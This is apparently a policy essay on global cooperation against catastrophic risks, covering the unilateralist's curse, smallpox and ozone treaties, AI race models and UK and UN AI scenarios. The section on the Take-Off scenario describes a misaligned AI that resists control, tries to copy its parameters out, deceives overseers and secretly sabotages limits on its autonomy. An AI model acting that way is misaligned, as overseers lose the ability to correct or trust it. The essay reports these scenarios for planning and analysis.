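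In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. This could reduce the need to monitor everybody, though a good map of dangerous technologies would itself be dangerous if it leaked. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so worldwide surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to contain. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it.

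### When well-meaning actors cause the harm

Defectors can mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge a proposal independently. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway.

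In the model, a proposal has a true value *V*, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one actor wrongly thinks a harmful proposal is good is 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one actor does is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor makes this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is about 97 per cent.

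The remedy is for each actor to be less willing to act alone. Actors can share their evidence, defer to existing institutions or take a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence as the number of capable actors rises. These measures work only on actors who care about the common good and know that others face the same choice, so they would not stop a terrorist.

The same mathematics applies when any member can block a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This is a problem for the OECD's call for unanimity, because if each of 193 governments has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good safeguard, there is almost no chance that all of them will accept it. Governments may therefore have to adopt a rule without unanimous consent, even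 if it only works when everyone obeys it.

Two replies question how often the curse matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions already manage much of the problem. For example, a chemist can safely send a promising molecule on for further testing even if it might have side effects, because later trials are there to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. This narrows the argument a good deal, but the argument still applies to the OECD's main examples.

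A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who defied the majority have mostly benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disagreed with doing so. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. A good average record is also less reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible.

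### Was partial cooperation enough before?

The OECD's account of the past is only partly right. Emissions are certainly concentrated, since the six largest emitters, counting the European Union as one, produce more than three-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases. But nobody yet knows whether partial cooperation will avert the worst of climate change, and even in Vulnerable World it is technology that stabilises emissions.

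Nuclear weapons fit even less well. Only nine states have them, but one of the larger nuclear powers could cause a global catastrophe on its own, so the world has depended for decades on near-flawless restraint from a few governments. Bostrom points out that the combined arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and that decades of effort have achieved only limited disarmament. Restraint has been easier because so few states have the weapons, and some historians think luck also helped a great deal.

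Two other cases come closer to real unanimity.

#### Smallpox

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link task, because the virus could return from any country where it still circulated. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, smallpox was endemic in about thirty countries and infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign during the Cold War.

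The campaign did not need every country to perform equally well. Health workers learned to find each outbreak quickly and vaccinate the people around it, which could stop transmission even where many others remained unvaccinated. Foreign donors and staff helped governments that could not have managed alone. There was also time to correct mistakes. When Somali officials concealed cases in 1976, they delayed eradication but did not prevent it.

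The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, but it also secretly developed the virus as a weapon, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention that it had ratified in 1975. The convention had no inspection system, and other governments learned how large the programme was only when Soviet scientists defected years later. Civilisation survived this violation because the Soviet government never used the weapon. A similar programme run by a group that wanted to use the weapon could have been catastrophic.

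Eradication may not be permanent either. By 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Anyone who could do the same with smallpox could now undo its eradication.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It could take effect without unanimity, once eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Members then made staying out expensive by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

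Even so, somebody cheated on the treaty, which required countries to end almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

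The ozone layer could tolerate several years of cheating because the damage depends on total emissions. A response delayed that long would be useless against a pathogen that spreads around the world in weeks. CFC-11 is also unusually easy to detect, because it has no natural source and mixes throughout the atmosphere. Even so, data from the stations could account for only about half of the increase, and only because the stations happened to be downwind of the source.

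### How many actors could cause a collapse now?

Controlling misaligned AI still seems to require cooperation from only a few parties. Developers need many thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable systems. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider chips a convenient point of control because large numbers of them are easy to detect and count. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of current AI development and wants the world to be able to halt that development.

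They expect that the number of countries needed for a halt would grow over time. The United States could pause alone for a while if it had a large lead, but with a small lead it would need China to pause too. A halt lasting years or decades would eventually have to cover everyone, because other countries would catch up. On this view, near-flawless collaboration becomes necessary only at a later stage, and governments could use the earlier stages to prepare.

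How long those stages last depends on how quickly the technology spreads. Barnett and Scher warn that more efficient training methods, computing spread over many sites and new national chip industries could weaken control. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are even harder to control because governments cannot recall them, even by treaty. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. If models become dangerous at a certain level of ability, a few leading developers may reach that level first, but many other people could have it soon afterwards. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how far the technology would have to spread to make a halt infeasible.

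Engineered pandemics probably already involve more potential actors, although making a dangerous pathogen still takes considerable skill. Governments could try to reduce the number of actors. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone else, and that governments should limit who can buy a synthesis machine. Thousands of laboratories would then depend on a few suppliers, much as AI developers depend on chip makers. However, companies already sell benchtop machines, so limiting access is becoming harder.

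### Surviving or stopping a defector

The OECD's claim that national strengths offer little protection is doubtful for pandemics. New Zealand's border controls kept deaths from Covid-19 very low until most people could get a vaccine. Better masks, clean indoor air, early-warning systems and faster vaccine production could also make a deliberate release less damaging, and might discourage some attackers. But Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. A pathogen that spread silently for months before killing people could defeat most of these measures.

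Some proposals for AI also rely on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare for dangerous developments without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both proposals could help with AI-enabled attacks and dangerous rivalry between states. It is much less clear how resilience would protect people from a misaligned system that was better than them at nearly everything, including finding weaknesses in their defences.

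Deterrence might restrain states that do not trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states are discouraged from trying to dominate others through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. This does not require a treaty, let alone a unanimous one. However, Barnett and Scher point out that it is stable only if states can see and reach each other's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. Deterrence also fails against people who do not care about surviving.

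A threat requires near-flawless collaboration only if many actors can cause it, one attempt is enough, defences cannot contain it and nobody can detect the attempt in time to stop it. A sufficiently bad engineered pandemic could meet all four conditions. Misaligned AI probably does not yet meet the first, but it could if dangerous systems became cheap to build or copy.

### When an AI race becomes a coordination problem

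While only a few countries are capable, it is possible to work out when caution would be in their own interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, do this for two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

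Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents catastrophic risks such as loss of control or new weapons.

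If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − *x*, which is worth (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but incurs the cost *c*. If the gain is greater than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were cautious. If the cost is greater, they are in a coordination game, where neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other stays cautious.

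For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 20. Both countries then race if *c* is 10, but if *c* is 30, both can safely be cautious, provided each believes the other will be.

That belief is essential, because accelerating is still the best response to a rival that accelerates. The rival has already created the danger, so a country that holds back suffers the same harm and only reduces its chance of being first. This reasoning assumes, much as the OECD does, that one reckless country creates all of the risk, and believing this can encourage other countries to defect once one has. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to the shared harm, it would do better to hold back even against a reckless rival.

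Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose their pace of development in repeated rounds until someone develops AGI. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if steady development is more rewarding in the meantime. A threat to retaliate next year is a weak deterrent if the race may be over by then. This suggests that governments should negotiate early, although the danger may look less convincing then.

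In all these games a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will, so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. If inspectors can count chips or check what a data centre is doing, neither government has to rely on the other's good intentions. The model is very simple, with two identical countries that agree about the risks and no companies or third countries. If American and Chinese leaders disagreed about the size of *c*, one might see a coordination game where the other saw a race worth winning.

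A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also models the United States and China, but its results are gloomier. In a single round, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. The two papers differ on whether repeated play helps, but both suggest that great powers could cooperate out of self-interest if they thought the shared danger was large enough.

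### The cost of demanding perfection

One objection to making near-flawless collaboration a goal is that it may encourage fatalism. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a global catastrophe, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. The sample was small, and the study did not test how people respond to demanding scenarios. Still, officials who already doubt that governments can manage limited cooperation are unlikely to know how to act on a call for unanimity. Several interviewees saw more promise in action outside government, which could start without a global agreement.

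Partial progress can be very valuable. If each of 193 states has a 1 per cent chance of defecting, halving that chance raises the probability of full compliance from 14 to 38 per cent, because the expected number of defectors falls from about two to about one. If thousands of capable people were determined to cause a catastrophe, halving their number would achieve almost nothing, which is why Bostrom turns to surveillance.

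But surveillance would have to be nearly perfect too. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If they all had the means and tried, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss about eight. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, police would have to investigate about eight million false alarms a year.

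## How the UK government built its AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes its method step by step, so it is easier to see how the British government chose its AI scenarios than how the OECD chose Vulnerable World. The office published a revised set in June 2026.

### From 27 uncertainties to 32 combinations

The team began in 2023 with desk research and workshops. Over 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed, including Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote Vulnerable World. The team then listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030.

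| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and people oversee it | An early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large technology companies control most systems | Start-ups and open-source developers run many of their own |
| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with new systems | Companies deploy systems before fully evaluating them |
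| Use | AI plays a limited part in daily life | AI is part of many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries regulate in different directions, with more conflict | Countries align their rules and share resources, with less conflict |

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office acknowledged that using only two outcomes was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it needed a manageable number. It later restored some of the detail by scoring each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

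### How a combination gets eliminated

To shorten the list, the team used general morphological analysis. This method breaks a complicated problem into a few factors, lists the possible outcomes of each, and rules out outcomes that could not plausibly occur together. Analysts check pairs of outcomes, which is much quicker than judging whole futures. There were 40 pairs, and rejecting any one would remove all 8 combinations containing it.

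The experts thought global cooperation would be difficult if access was uncontrolled, presumably because governments can promise little about systems that anyone can download. Rejecting the pairing of open access with high cooperation would leave 24 combinations. If the team also rejected unsafe systems with high use, because people would not trust them, 18 would remain, since two of the eight combinations containing that pair would already be gone. Rejecting low capability with high use would then leave 15. This example draws on the experts' published views about which outcomes fit together, but the team may have rejected different pairs.

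The real analysis left 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough.

A few judgements therefore largely determine which futures are considered. If the experts wrongly consider one pair impossible, a quarter of the possible futures are excluded. This is a particular worry for global catastrophes, which could easily come from a combination that seemed odd beforehand. The team does seem to have been fairly tolerant of odd combinations. One of the final scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, has the highest score for safety and the lowest for cooperation, although the experts thought that safe systems fitted best with high cooperation.

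The office named 29 experts from outside the British government, six of whom worked at Google DeepMind. None was listed as working for a Chinese institution, which is a weakness because the group had to judge how far China and the West might cooperate.

Unpredictable Advanced AI was the scenario closest to Vulnerable World. In it, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and the large companies take weeks to catch up. By 2030, intelligence services have learned that terrorist groups are using these tools to develop biological weapons. The scenario scored 5 for capability and access, and 1 for safety and cooperation.

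### The Bletchley summit and a late publication

The Government Office for Science developed the scenarios quickly because the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Future risks of frontier AI*, which the office published in October as background for the summit, already included the five scenarios, to help policymakers develop proposals that could withstand uncertainty. In it, the office thanked experts for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines". The office later warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives by working so quickly.

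At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on managing the risks of AI together. There is no public evidence that the scenarios affected its wording. Diplomats usually negotiate such texts well in advance, so a paper published this late was unlikely to change this one.

The full report is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until 28 April 2025, nearly 18 months after the summit. The reason for the delay is unclear. Civil servants may have used the report internally, but it was partly out of date by the time outsiders could read it. Each scenario imagined turning points in 2025, and a third of that year had already passed. The report's main example of an autonomous agent was AutoGPT, which often got stuck in a loop.

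### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The report keeps the five uncertainties from the first set of scenarios, renames some of them, and adds labour displacement as a sixth. The first set had treated the effect on jobs as part of how widely people used AI. After comments from reviewers, the office separated the two because many people could use AI without losing their jobs to it.

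The office now rates each uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest outcome it considers plausible by 2030 and 5 is the highest. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in mid-2026, and a security score of 5 still allows for some malicious use.

Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but there is no sign that the office worked through them. It says it used the same methodology as before, yet it describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set. This is probably because it was revising existing scenarios. It had decided that the old uncertainties still covered the main questions, and four of the five new narratives develop earlier ones. Labour displacement also depends heavily on capability and adoption, so many of the extra combinations would have added little. Revising the old scenarios probably saved a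 lot of time, but the new set still has some of the gaps left by the 2023 vote.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
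| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(These scores come from the headings in the narratives. Some of the chart descriptions differ, including one that puts cooperation in Augmented Growth at about 4.)

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, people limit what AI may do alone, and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones, and attackers gain an advantage over defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI becomes able to do most of a remote employee's work. Augmented Growth leads to a boom in which most people keep their jobs. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and British unemployment rises to recession levels.

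The office added the new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, which the office merged into what became Take-Off because the two overlapped. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, though, almost anyone could use the most dangerous systems, while in Take-Off the American government and a few companies control them.

As a result, no scenario in the current set combines extremely capable AI with wide access. Open Frontier has wide access but a capability score of 1, which is still enough for automated cyberattacks that last weeks and rogue systems that evade shutdown. Near-flawless collaboration would matter most if thousands of people could each run a system capable of causing a global catastrophe. The 2023 set is a better starting point for officials who want to explore that situation.

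### Take-Off

From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform experts at nearly all mental work, partly because AI has automated AI research. America's leading companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls the most advanced systems. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. Britain, as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gets limited access to the American systems several months after the US government does.

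During training, the leading system becomes misaligned and starts to resist human control. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy its trained parameters to an outside server. But the system is so skilled at deception that each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work, and nobody can verify the system's reasoning. People dismiss the warnings because they are afraid of losing the race, and they give the system control of critical infrastructure. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. Humans still formally approve the big decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand.

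No catastrophe has happened by 2030. The economy is growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom, although unemployment is above recession levels. The office describes the worst outcomes in a short outlook to 2040. The system could disrupt infrastructure, manipulate powerful people or misuse its scientific abilities to keep or gain power, and in the most extreme case it could threaten humanity's existence. Like Vulnerable World, the scenario stops before the disaster, which makes it more useful for planning because officials can still ask what they would do.

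Preventing Take-Off would not require near-flawless collaboration among all states, because only two countries are near the front. An agreement between them could remove much of the pressure to ignore warnings. This is closer to RAND's two-country race than to the OECD's amateurs in home laboratories. But an agreement to slow down would not guarantee safety, since even a careful developer could fail to notice an AI's hidden goal.

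The office takes this kind of future more seriously than it did in 2023. The first report treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", meaning it was possible but unlikely by 2030. Take-Off, now one of the five main scenarios, includes the rapid self-improvement that the wildcard described, though its AI falls slightly short of surpassing every human at everything.

### How much cooperation the top score means

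At the bottom of the cooperation scale, rivalry over powerful and military AI causes fragmentation and conflict. The top of the scale is still far from near-flawless collaboration because countries compete strategically and build military AI, although they agree on shared standards for governing it and supply chains are fairly stable.

Augmented Growth is the only scenario that scores 5 for cooperation. After some dangerous incidents, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Countries only partly comply with wider international rules, compliance is hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some countries are cheating. In the 2023 set, the highest cooperation score was only 3.

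Take-Off and Transformation Economy both score 1, but for different reasons, which a single number for standards, conflict and supply chains doesn't show. In Take-Off, the arms race is as tense as the Cold War, and states take risks because even a small lead might let a rival disable their defences. In Transformation Economy, the text on cooperation is mostly about Britain's dependence on foreign technology and its weak position in negotiations.

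The low ceiling is reasonable for scenarios set in 2030, because it is hard to imagine every capable state accepting strict inspections within four years. But it also means that no scenario combines very good cooperation with a catastrophe caused by a single defector, so officials cannot test their plans against that case. Augmented Growth scores 5 for security despite the suspected cheating, because technical safeguards and AI-assisted defences prevent most large-scale harm. In effect, the office assumes that partial cooperation would be enough for several years at that level of capability. It is less confident in its outlook to 2040, since dangerous systems could still spread if governments cannot enforce the safeguards worldwide.

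### Backcasting, stress tests and shocks

The office recommends three exercises, and two of them give officials a way to bring near-flawless collaboration back in.

In backcasting, a team chooses the future it wants and works backwards to the present. It works out what would have to happen by each date, which steps depend on others, and which steps it controls or can only influence. Suppose the goal is that by 2030 international inspectors can check every data centre able to train a dangerous AI system. The inspectors might need legal access by 2029, so the United States and China would have to agree by 2028 on what inspectors may see. Before that, researchers would need a way to check chips without exposing company secrets. Britain could fund that research now, but it could only try to persuade the two larger powers to use it. Officials who started from today's programmes instead of the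 goal might take much longer to notice this dependence.

A stress test starts with a policy and asks the same questions about it in every scenario. What would make it easier or harder to carry out? Would it look like a success in 2030? Who would gain or lose? What should the government start, stop or change now? As an illustration, imagine that Britain decided to test every leading AI model before its release in the country:

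- **Slow Burn.** The policy would probably work fairly well, since progress is slower and defences generally keep up.
- **Open Frontier.** Users could remove a model's safeguards after it had passed the test.
- **Augmented Growth.** Shared standards would help, though some foreign developers might evade them.
- **Transformation Economy.** Britain would have little leverage if the two dominant American companies refused to take part.
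- **Take-Off.** Britain would receive the most dangerous system months after the US government had begun using it, and the system might hide its goals well enough to pass.

The policy fails in different ways, so officials might negotiate early access now and fund research on detecting deception. They would also learn that testing models before release is not enough if people can alter them afterwards.

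The third exercise tests a plan against shocks, which the office sorts into policies that unexpectedly fail, trends that unexpectedly stop, and events that nobody expected. Its example of an unexpected event is universal support for industry safety standards. This is the closest either report comes to near-flawless collaboration, although some supporters might not obey the standards. The exercise could still help a foreign ministry, which might find that it had no inspectors or draft treaty ready if rival powers suddenly became willing to agree.

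### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. *Future risks of frontier AI* gives some of its reasons for distrusting quantitative forecasts, which often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, draw on a narrow pool of experts, and can leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance. The experts the office consulted in 2023 gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for the arrival of an early form of AGI, and some thought it would never arrive.

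More data has not settled how fast AI will improve. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, of the longest software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. An annex to the same report gives a slower doubling time of about seven months. If the slower trend continued until the end of 2030, AI could complete tasks that take a person nearly two years of full-time work. If the faster trend continued, the tasks would take a person thousands of years, and the measure would no longer mean much. The office rightly warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark.

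A department that thought Take-Off had a 1 per cent chance would prepare differently from one that thought it had a 30 per cent chance. Without guidance on probabilities, some readers will treat the five scenarios as equally likely, and others will plan for the one that suits them.

Judgements about likelihood still enter the process. The 2023 team removed combinations it found particularly implausible, and the office's key findings include confident statements about what will probably happen by 2030. These judgements are harder to check without numbers. The office could have published a range of expert estimates beside the scenarios, including the disagreements, and updated it every year. It does usefully ask readers to choose signs that would show which future was approaching, but separate departments may choose different signs and reach different conclusions.

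### Should they include British policy?

The office also wrote the scenarios "policy off", with no new action by the British government. This makes stress tests easier to interpret, because if a scenario already contained a strict British AI law, officials could not easily tell whether a good result came from their own proposal or from the law. Leaving out new policy also spares civil servants from publishing guesses about what ministers will do.

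The assumption that the government would do nothing before 2030 makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic, and the Government Office for Science itself called it implausible. It also made every scenario in the first set bleak, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The office deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario.

The office commissioned workshops in three places, where 32 people discussed the scenarios. They ranked safety above AI's other qualities and preferred AI Disappoints, the future in which the technology falls short. One participant liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The office acknowledged that its focus on risks probably made the opportunities harder for participants to grasp, although they had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing any scenarios.

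The rule is also hard to follow consistently. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain. A British official who used that scenario to test a campaign for international standards would partly be testing a policy that had already succeeded in it. In the other scenarios, the US and Chinese governments can take over companies and restrict exports, while the British government does nothing new. This is a poor way to study near-flawless collaboration, which depends on the choices of every capable government, including Britain's.

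### Evidence that departments use them

In 2026 the office wrote that departments across government had used the first set widely and that it was in "regular demand". This is the office's own account, and Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade-press article on the new set, gave no independent example of use. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops for the 2026 scenarios, but contributing is weaker evidence than use because officials can attend a workshop without reading the final report.

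The best-documented case is the Department of Health and Social Care, whose staff contributed an account of their work to the Government Office for Science report. They assumed AI would become highly capable and kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. They extended each one further into the future and examined what it would mean for patients, staff, health services and social care. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used the answers to refine the scenarios.

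This is the serious use the office had hoped departments would make of the scenarios. The team also made its own judgement about likelihood, dropping both scenarios in which AI progress slows. The account describes the method but does not identify any health policy that changed as a result. The team narrowed global cooperation to whether Britain builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. Those are sensible questions for a health department, but they leave out whether countries could work together to stop a dangerous AI system.

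## What the scenarios test in international institutions

An exercise on whether countries could work together to stop a dangerous AI system is more useful if it separately tests each job an international institution would have to do, because cooperation can break down at several points. For example, a government may notice the danger and keep quiet, or every government may accept a ban that nobody can check.

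| Function | Question an exercise could answer | What observers could record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and reporting the threat | Would the country where it began tell the others? | Time from the first sign to the first warning abroad |
| Agreeing who or what caused it | Would rival governments accept the same evidence? | Who disputes the finding, and why |
| Deciding in time | Could the body reach a decision under its voting rule while action was still useful? | Time taken, compared with time left |
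| Bringing in non-members and companies | Would everyone able to cause or stop the threat take part? | Who joins, and what they want in return |
| Verifying compliance | Could inspectors tell a cheat from a state that complied? | Cheats missed and false accusations |
| Enforcing against a holdout | What would members do if someone refused? | Penalties they would really impose, and who breaks ranks |

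Threats differ in how many of the six functions they require. For a best-shot problem, such as deflecting an asteroid, one capable country may be able to act without most of them. Nearly all are needed for a weakest-link problem, such as preventing the release of an engineered pathogen. If each function worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work together about 53 per cent of the time.

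### How the OECD would do in a Vulnerable World

Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer at a company in China warns in 2035 that the company will finish training a self-improving AI system in three weeks, without reliable safeguards. They do not work through how the OECD itself would perform.

The OECD would probably hear about this late. It monitors AI incidents, but mainly through news reports, which cover public accidents much better than secret projects. Its members' intelligence services might know more, but would have little reason to tell an organisation that mostly deals with economic policy.

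The OECD would do better at assessing the evidence. It has technical staff and a good reputation for analysis, and the experts at its 2022 workshop wanted it to play this role. But China is not a member, and its government could easily dismiss the OECD's findings.

Deciding in time would be very hard. Under the OECD's founding convention, decisions need the agreement of all members, so any member can block one. A member can also abstain and let the others go ahead, but it is then not bound by the decision. Even members that vote in favour are not bound until they have completed their own constitutional procedures, which could easily take longer than three weeks. If the company were American, the United States could veto any action or abstain.

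The OECD is better at bringing in outsiders than its membership suggests. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 countries and jurisdictions in an OECD-led negotiation, including China, agreed on a minimum tax for large multinational companies. Several leading AI companies also voluntarily report to the OECD on how they manage risks. But the tax deal took years to negotiate, and companies write the AI reports themselves.

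The OECD would fail at verification because it usually relies on peer review, in which officials from other countries examine a government's policies with that government's consent. It has no right to enter a data centre, even in a member state.

It would also fail at enforcement because it cannot punish anyone. The tax deal partly solves this problem by letting other countries collect tax that a holdout does not, so countries gain little by staying out. However, in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from important parts of the scheme, after pressure from Washington. A similar exemption for the most powerful participant might defeat a ban on dangerous AI, even though a tax system can survive one.

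The OECD was not designed to handle emergencies, so none of this is a criticism of it as an economic organisation. Its foresight team recognised the trade-off between staying a small, nimble group of like-minded countries and dealing with problems that such a group cannot solve alone.

### The United Nations' survey and scenarios

The United Nations includes almost every state, so it avoids the OECD's most obvious weakness, its limited membership. In 2021 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a regular report on global risks and an "emergency platform" for responding to global shocks.

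The United Nations (2024) based its first *Global Risk Report* on a survey conducted between February and May 2024. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, including 83 from governments. Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks. Each respondent also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify five randomly chosen risks, make them less likely and limit their damage, so only about 200 people assessed preparedness for any one risk. Nearly half of all respondents were from Europe or North America.

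On a scale from 1 to 7, institutions scored 4.7 on average for identifying risks and 4.1 for each of the other two tasks. Respondents picked weak governance or coordination as a main barrier to managing risks 1,568 times and a lack of political consensus 1,388 times, but inadequate funding only 640 times. These results fit the OECD example, where deciding and enforcing are harder than understanding the problem.

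Opinions about preparedness are weak evidence of how well institutions would actually perform. Respondents rated institutions least prepared for "space-based events", which include asteroid impacts, and best prepared for inaction on climate change. Yet governments have a warning network and a planning group for asteroids and have practised using them. Respondents may have been thinking of solar storms, which are in the same category, or may not have known about the asteroid groups.

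The report also contains four scenarios running to 2050. In Breakdown, cooperation fails and major ice shelves collapse. In Status Quo, slow and uncoordinated institutions cannot cope with a convincing fake video of a country preparing for war against an ally. In Progress, better cooperation limits a pandemic. In Breakthrough, governments and companies fix a worldwide cybersecurity failure within hours.

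These scenarios illustrate the benefits of cooperation, but they cannot test it. The level of cooperation in each scenario is fixed before the crisis begins. Each level is also paired with a different crisis, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference in outcomes comes from cooperation and how much from the crisis. Melting ice shelves would be harder to fix within hours than a computer failure, however well governments cooperated. It would have been more informative to put the same pandemic in all four worlds and describe who reported it, who decided what to do and who refused.

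### What happened to the emergency platform

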